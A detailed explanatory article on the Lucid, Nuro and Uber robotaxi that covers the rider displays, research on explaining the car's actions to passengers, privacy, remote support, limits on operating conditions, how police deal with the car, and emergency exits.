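In their January release, Lucid and its partners said the driving view would show "what the robotaxi sees and its planned path in real-time", for example when it yields to pedestrians, slows at traffic lights, changes lanes or drops off a passenger.

Uber's designers have to leave nearly all of the vehicle's decisions off the screen, so Engadget's description of it as showing "all the decisions it makes while driving" can't be literally true. Lucid says the vehicle makes hundreds of decisions per second. At 300 per second, a 20-minute ride would involve 360,000 decisions, while a passenger reading four words per second without a break would read only 4,800 words.

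For a lane change, the planned path is probably the most useful thing on the screen. If the line bends into the next lane two seconds before the car moves, the rider can expect the sideways motion. A headrest or a lorry may block the rider's view of a traffic light, so drawing the red light on the screen would explain why the car is slowing down.

The picture also has to keep up with the car. At 25 mph, a half-second delay would put the drawn car 5.6 metres behind its true position, more than its own length. A passenger might then see a parked van on the screen just after passing it. The companies haven't said how long the delay is.

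The software could draw the driving view directly from the list of objects that Nuro's model produces. Explaining a stop in text is harder, because the software must determine why the car stopped. A simple program could display "Waiting for pedestrians" whenever the planned speed is zero and a pedestrian's predicted track crosses the car's path. But Nuro's end-to-end model may have stopped the car for something else, such as a cyclist approaching behind the pedestrian.

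Engineers could check the message by replaying the scene in simulation without the pedestrian. If the simulated car still waited, the pedestrian was either not the reason or not the only one. Nuro hasn't said how the software chooses its messages or how often they give the right reason.

### "Waiting for pedestrians"

An image in Lucid's May post shows a screen with a top-down map and the message "Waiting for pedestrians". GeekRadar describes the same image as showing a planned right turn across a crossing. Lucid's text for the image refers to a dashboard screen, while GeekRadar calls it the passenger display, so second-row riders may see something slightly different.

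The message is useful because a passenger in the back may not see someone in front of the car. If a headrest 30 cm wide is 75 cm from the rider's eyes and the crossing is 7.5 metres away, the headrest hides about 2.4 metres of the crossing from both eyes. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would be out of sight for 1.7 seconds, and for longer if the front seat or the car's roof pillar blocked more of the view.

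The car may also have to wait while the crossing is still empty. Say it has stopped 4 metres before a crossing 3 metres wide. To clear the crossing completely, it must travel those 7 metres plus its own length of 5 metres. If it accelerates gently from rest, at 1.5 metres per second squared, this takes

√(2 × 12 ÷ 1.5) = 4 seconds.

In that time a pedestrian walks 5.6 metres. The car should therefore wait for someone who is about to cross and is less than 5.6 metres from its path, even if they are still on the pavement. A rider who looked out at an empty crossing might think the car was stuck. The message and a figure drawn at the kerb would correct that impression.

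The message doesn't show how long the wait will last. It may still help the rider decide whether to call for help, because a message that stays on the screen long after everyone has crossed suggests that something is wrong. A blind passenger would need to hear the message, and the companies haven't said whether the car reads its messages aloud.

### Do explanations help passengers?

Lucid writes that it wants the vehicle's confidence "to become the rider's confidence". Researchers have tested this idea on other systems, mostly in simulators, with mixed results.

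In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo, Jo and colleagues used mixed reality to add graphics to passengers' view of the road in real cars. The graphics showed what the car had perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings without adding mental effort, even when the graphics gave no reason for the car's actions.

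That is encouraging for Uber, whose driving view also shows what the car detects. But mixed reality can place a marker directly over a pedestrian, while Uber's riders have to look down at a screen and match a drawn figure to a person outside. This takes more effort and may make some of them carsick.

The timing of an explanation also seems to matter. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had 32 people each try four versions of an automated car in a driving simulator. One gave no explanation, one explained its actions beforehand, one explained them afterward, and one explained an action and then asked the person to approve or reject it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained itself beforehand, but the researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload. On this evidence, the planned path, which riders can see before a manoeuvre,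 may build more trust than a message that appears once the car has stopped, though neither would necessarily calm a nervous passenger.

"Waiting for pedestrians" gives both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues (2015) tested this combination in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, a simulator experiment with 64 people and a car that braked automatically. Participants drove worst when the car announced only what it was doing, as in "The car is braking". They preferred hearing only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead". Hearing both led to the safest driving but also more negative feelings. However, the participants were drivers who had to stay ready to act, whereas a robotaxi passenger can ignore a message that would distract a driver.

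*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim, Kirsh and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a self-driving car's explanations affected 232 people in a driving simulation. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. They also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, even though the driving itself did not change. If 99% of Uber's messages were correct and a ride had 30 of them, about a quarter of rides would include at least one mistake.

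Uber could hide some mistakes by keeping the messages vague, but specific messages can make passengers feel safer. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya, Jirotka and colleagues put 39 people in an immersive simulator. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car's perception made few errors, but they became more anxious when the explanations revealed its errors. That anxiety may be reasonable if, for example, the car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian.

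A polished display can also make people trust a car too much. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study of 59 Swedish drivers in snow, in which only one of two groups saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. Drivers who saw it trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to. Robotaxi riders can't take control, but they decide whether to ask the car to pull over and whether to book it again. The three companies haven't said whether their driving view shows any uncertainty. If it draws every pedestrian with the same outline, riders can't tell which detections are uncertain.

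Based on these studies, the driving view will probably help many passengers understand the car, but the evidence that it will make them calmer is weaker. The studies mostly measured feelings with questionnaires. Uber could run a better test by hiding the written messages on a random half of its rides and comparing how often people contact support. If the messages cut that rate from 2% of rides to 1%, Uber would need about 2,300 rides in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars giving 20 rides a day each could provide those rides in less than three days.

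### What Uber's employees have reported

Nuro announced the first employee rides on 13 April 2026 in *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment*. According to heise's *Uber tests Lucid robotaxis in San Francisco*, Nuro wanted the employees to evaluate the whole trip, including "the in-vehicle experience". Electrek reports that the companies planned to use the feedback to refine the service.

Neither outlet quotes an employee who has taken a ride. GeekRadar notes that the announcement of driverless tests in November also included no data on riders' experience. The companies haven't described any changes to the screens in response to employees' feedback. The software upgrades that Kothari reports for November's test cars may affect only how the cars drive.

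Even detailed feedback from the early rides would be a limited test of the screens, because the passengers worked for the company that designed the interface and most of them probably knew the Uber app well. They also had a safety operator in the front seat who could explain an unexpected stop. The planned driverless rides for employees will be more informative, because passengers will have to rely on the screen and the support line for that explanation.

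Uber will also need to test with many riders to find uncommon problems. If 1 person in 20 misunderstands a message, a test with 20 riders has a 36% chance of missing the problem. With 60 riders, the chance falls to about 5%. Tourists, older people and first-time robotaxi riders may misunderstand the message more often than Uber's staff do.

### Cameras, microphones and remembered settings

The companies didn't mention cabin cameras, microphones or stored preferences in their January release, and Nuro doesn't mention them in its description of the rider controls. The consumer Gravity has at least one camera that watches the driver, but it is unclear whether the robotaxi keeps it or adds others that cover the passenger seats.

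Uber has good reason to want cameras in the cabin, since there is no driver to notice a forgotten phone, a spilled drink or a passenger who has fallen ill. Waymo's cars have them. Calling support through the car would also require a microphone, and riders would want to know whether it records only during the call or throughout the trip, and who can listen.

How long Uber keeps the video would depend mainly on company policy and the law, because storage costs wouldn't force the company to delete it quickly. A camera that records 2 megabits per second for 16 hours a day produces about 14 gigabytes. A hundred cars with one camera each would produce 1.4 terabytes a day, or 43 terabytes a month, which a large company can easily afford to keep.

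The car has to receive at least a name and an address before its screens can greet "Anderson" and show the destination. Lucid and its partners promise that riders can "personalize" the journey, but this could mean only that they can change the settings during each trip. If Uber saves a preferred temperature or playlist, it may store it in the rider's account and send it to the next car. A car that saves a music login has to erase it before another passenger gets in.

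The companies haven't published rules for any of this data or said how they would divide it among themselves. Once the service opens, Californians will be able to use the state's privacy law, which lets residents ask a large company what personal information it has collected about them and, with some exceptions, request its deletion.

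## Stopping early, getting help and handling emergencies

If a trip goes wrong, riders can use the cabin screens to ask the car to pull over or to contact support. The driving software can also end a trip by itself if something fails or the weather turns bad, and police or firefighters can stop the car from outside.

### When a rider asks the car to pull over

Riders can "request the vehicle to pull-over", according to the companies' CES announcement, reproduced in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber Unveil Robotaxi at CES* (2026). The word "request" suggests that the car looks for a suitable place to stop instead of braking at once. The companies haven't said how it picks the place, how long the search may take or what the screen shows in the meantime.

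Some delay in stopping is unavoidable. Slowing gently from 45 mph, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 10 seconds and about 100 metres. On a street full of parked cars, the robotaxi also has to find a gap. If gaps occur at random, about once every 300 metres, a car travelling at 25 mph would take about 27 seconds on average to reach one, but 1 request in 20 would take more than 80 seconds. Some riders, such as one who is about to be sick, can't wait that long.

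An emergency option to stop in the lane would be faster, but riders might then step out into moving traffic. Riders could indicate on the screen whether the stop is urgent, and the map could show the chosen spot.

The doors also have to unlock. According to the consumer Lucid Gravity's owner's manual, the doors lock automatically above 1.2 mph and, if one setting is on, unlock when the driver shifts into Park. If the robotaxi works the same way, stopping with the brakes alone won't unlock them.

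### When a rider contacts support

The support button connects riders to a person, but the companies haven't said whether that person works for Uber or Nuro, or whether the car keeps driving during the call. What the agent is able to do also matters, because someone who can only refund a fare can do little for a rider stuck at a junction.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's new rules, distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to stop, while the software drives. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Nuro's April 2026 plan for Texas police and fire crews assigns a remote assistant to monitor the Gravity when nobody is in the driver's seat. The plan also says staff may be able to "maneuver the vehicle via teleoperation" if responders ask, which sounds like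 remote driving.

Remote driving depends on a fast connection. If sending the video and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car moving at 5 mph travels about 0.7 metres before it acts on the remote driver's response to what the video showed. California asks companies for their average and maximum delays as part of the safety case, but Nuro gives no figures in its Texas plan.

California also requires a two-way link between passengers and remote staff, for use when a failure endangers the passengers or stops the car from working properly. The company has to monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and explain what happens if the connection drops. The clause on passengers sets no time limit for answering them, although the company must answer police and fire crews within 30 seconds.

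Slow answers from remote staff have already left some cars in another fleet blocking traffic. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that its staff fell behind.

A support centre that normally copes well can fail in this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 cars each call once every four hours and a call lasts two minutes on average. If the calls arrive at random, the chance of waiting more than 30 seconds is 18% with two people on duty but only about 0.5% with four, according to a standard queueing formula (Erlang C). If 40 cars call at once, even four people need about 20 minutes to deal with them all.

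### When a part fails or the weather turns bad

In this case Nuro's software stops the car without waiting for the rider. It has to detect that the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, and then bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as "a stable, stopped condition".

The table compares the limits on driverless operation in Nuro's Texas plan with those in the California DMV (2026) permit list, updated on 5 November. The last column comes from Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), which covers a robotaxi built without a steering wheel.

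| Condition | Gravity in Texas | Gravity in California | Zoox in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Houston area | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | Parts of Foster City and San Francisco |
| Speed | 45 mph, on surface streets with a limit of 45 mph or less | 45 mph | Roads with a limit of up to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco |
| Time of day | Day and night | Day and night | Day and night |
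| Rain | Light | Light | Up to moderate |
| Fog | Light to moderate | Light to moderate | Light |
| Snow or ice | Car stops | Not among the approved conditions | Excluded |
| Wind | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded above 25 mph |
| Flooded or debris-covered roads | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

California's limits on speed, hours and weather match those in Texas. With a safety operator on board, the Texas plan also allows highways and speeds of up to 70 mph. San Francisco is outside the two approved California counties, so Nuro needs further approval to test there without a driver. It would also have to apply to add a new type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

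Kothari reported in May, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, that Nuro wasn't yet authorized to offer paid rides. The California DMV's permit list could mislead readers about this because it includes Nuro among the companies that may deploy self-driving vehicles, the stage after testing. But that entry names no vehicle and has a speed limit of 25 to 35 mph, so it probably dates from Nuro's earlier delivery business.

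Nuro's weather limits leave it unclear what the car should do if rain becomes moderate during a trip. The car may drive in light rain and must stop in heavy rain, snow, ice or heavy fog. Nuro writes that it doesn't use autonomous mode outside the listed conditions, which should exclude moderate rain, but moderate rain isn't on its list of reasons to stop during a trip. Nuro gives no thresholds, but meteorologists commonly use "moderate" for about 2.5 to 7.6 mm an hour, which is not unusual in a Bay Area winter.

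When bad weather stops the car, it waits until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. The companies haven't said what the screen would show riders, or whether Uber would send a human driver to collect them. A sudden downpour could stop every robotaxi in the area and cause the same rush of support calls as a power cut. Uber could prevent much of this by refusing bookings when the forecast is bad.

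The state's definition doesn't require the car to leave the traffic lane before stopping, so where it stops matters. If it stopped in a lane in heavy fog, a driver approaching at 45 mph might see only 60 metres ahead. If that driver took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 4 metres per second squared, they would still be doing about 29 mph on reaching the robotaxi. Turning into a side street before stopping would be much safer, if the car is still able to.

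The duplicate steering and brakes that Lucid advertises should let the car continue after some faults, but a failure of the driving software itself could leave it unable to choose a safe place to stop. California therefore asks applicants to describe a separate "failure mitigation strategy" for bringing the car to a controlled stop when the main system can't.

The backup has to keep steering while it brakes, perhaps along the last path the software planned before it failed. Braking in a straight line would be simpler, but it could take the car out of its lane on a bend. In the earlier example, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, going straight for that distance would take it about 4 metres off course, more than the width of a lane. In the Texas plan, Nuro doesn't describe a backup that keeps steering.

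Reports required by California's new rules should eventually show how often driverless cars get stuck. Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies must file monthly reports on every immobilized car, giving the time, the road's speed limit and the car's coordinates to four decimal places. These coordinates are precise to about 10 metres, so they will usually identify the street but may not show whether the car reached the kerb.

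### When police or firefighters have to deal with the car

To stop the Gravity, an officer uses lights and a siren, as with any other car, and the software has to detect them and pull the car over. According to Nuro, the stopped car disables its motors, locks its brakes so that it can't roll, and turns on its hazard lights to show that autonomous mode is off. Nuro still advises officers not to stand in front of or behind the car.

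Hazard lights are ambiguous because the Gravity also turns them on after a serious fault. To be certain, officers can call Nuro's emergency hotline and identify the car by its ID number, number plate and location. After a traffic stop, the car won't start driving itself again until an officer tells a remote specialist that it may. This protects an officer leaning in at the window. But if the officer leaves without giving permission, the riders could be stuck until Nuro reaches someone authorized to release the car.

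Zoox gives responders more ways to communicate with its vehicle. Green exterior lights mean it is in autonomous mode. Responders can speak to remote staff by intercom at the doors, and staff can play recorded warnings, including one that the vehicle is about to move. Zoox also tells officers to treat passengers as riders, not as representatives of the company. Nuro doesn't mention an outside intercom in its Texas plan, where a phone call is the main way to reach its staff.

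That may have to change in California. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for, renewing or modifying a driverless testing permit have had to certify that police and fire crews near the car can reach remote staff by voice within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as an officer directs or let the officer move it. Nuro got its permit in the spring, so it may not have had to certify this at first.

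The same rules let emergency officials declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 km in that time, so it could reach a fire before the order arrives.

After a crash, the Gravity won't try to drive itself. A Nuro specialist calls the emergency services if needed, and Nuro sends an employee and tows the car. The rescue sheet from Lucid (2025) calls for a flatbed truck, so clearing a blocked lane could take a while. The steering wheel might help, since a person can drive the Gravity manually, but Nuro's Texas plan doesn't explain how an officer would take over.

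Parts of that plan seem to come from a document about another vehicle. Nuro lists engine oil among the fluids that may leak from the Gravity, which has no engine. The list is identical to the one for Nuro's test Priuses, which are hybrids with engines. Lucid's own rescue sheet doesn't list engine oil.

Nuro also describes the electrolyte in the Gravity's lithium-ion battery as a potassium hydroxide solution. Nickel-metal hydride batteries, like those in the Priuses, contain that kind of alkaline liquid, but lithium-ion batteries normally contain a flammable organic solvent. This mistake is more serious than the one about engine oil, because firefighters choose protective equipment based on the chemicals they expect. Another page gives Nuro's operating areas "as of July 2024", a year before the three companies announced their agreement.

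The plan also has no instructions for checking whether passengers are on board or helping them out. California requires its version of the plan to include both.

### Getting out without power

If the car loses low-voltage power, the outside door handles and the windows stop working, but the inside handles still open every door, according to Lucid's owner's manual. The rider has to pull the handle past its first stop to a second one, which releases the latch mechanically. The manual covers the consumer car, but Lucid hasn't announced any changes to the robotaxi's doors.

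Using the ordinary handle for emergency release is sensible because the Gravity's riders don't have to search for a hidden lever. The U.S. Fire Administration warns that emergency releases in electric cars "may not be obvious" and may not look like door handles. But a rider who pulls the handle as far as usual and finds the door still shut may assume that it is locked. An owner can practise at home, but a taxi rider would need a label on the door, since the screens may also have lost power. The companies haven't said whether there will be one.

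Child locks could cause the opposite problem. They stop the inside handles from opening the rear doors, so if they stayed on after a family's trip, they could trap the next riders in the back. A power failure turns the locks off, which lets adults out but also lets a small child open a door into traffic.

A third-row passenger would have a harder time getting out. The consumer car has a switch that slides the second-row seats and a lever that tilts their backrests. Nuro's guide lists the seats among the equipment that stops working without low-voltage power, so the passenger would probably have to tilt a backrest with the lever and climb over it.

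If the airbags deploy, the doors unlock and the outside handles extend, but someone still has to open the doors. If those handles don't work, Lucid tells rescuers to break a window and reach for the inside handle. All the windows are laminated with a plastic layer that holds broken glass together, so rescuers may need special cutters. Lucid also warns that a collision can damage both the electrical and the mechanical releases.

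The consumer Gravity sold in Europe automatically alerts the emergency services after a crash, according to Euro NCAP (2025), the European crash-test organization. The companies haven't said whether the robotaxi does the same or relies on Nuro's remote staff to call them.

Zoox's exit is less familiar but better marked. Riders normally open the doors from a touchscreen, and the powered doors keep working for about five minutes after a crash, until the 12-volt batteries run down. Each side of the cabin also has an emergency handle, which a flashing red light marks after a collision. Riders pull the handle up and, if the power is out, hold it there while they drag the door open.
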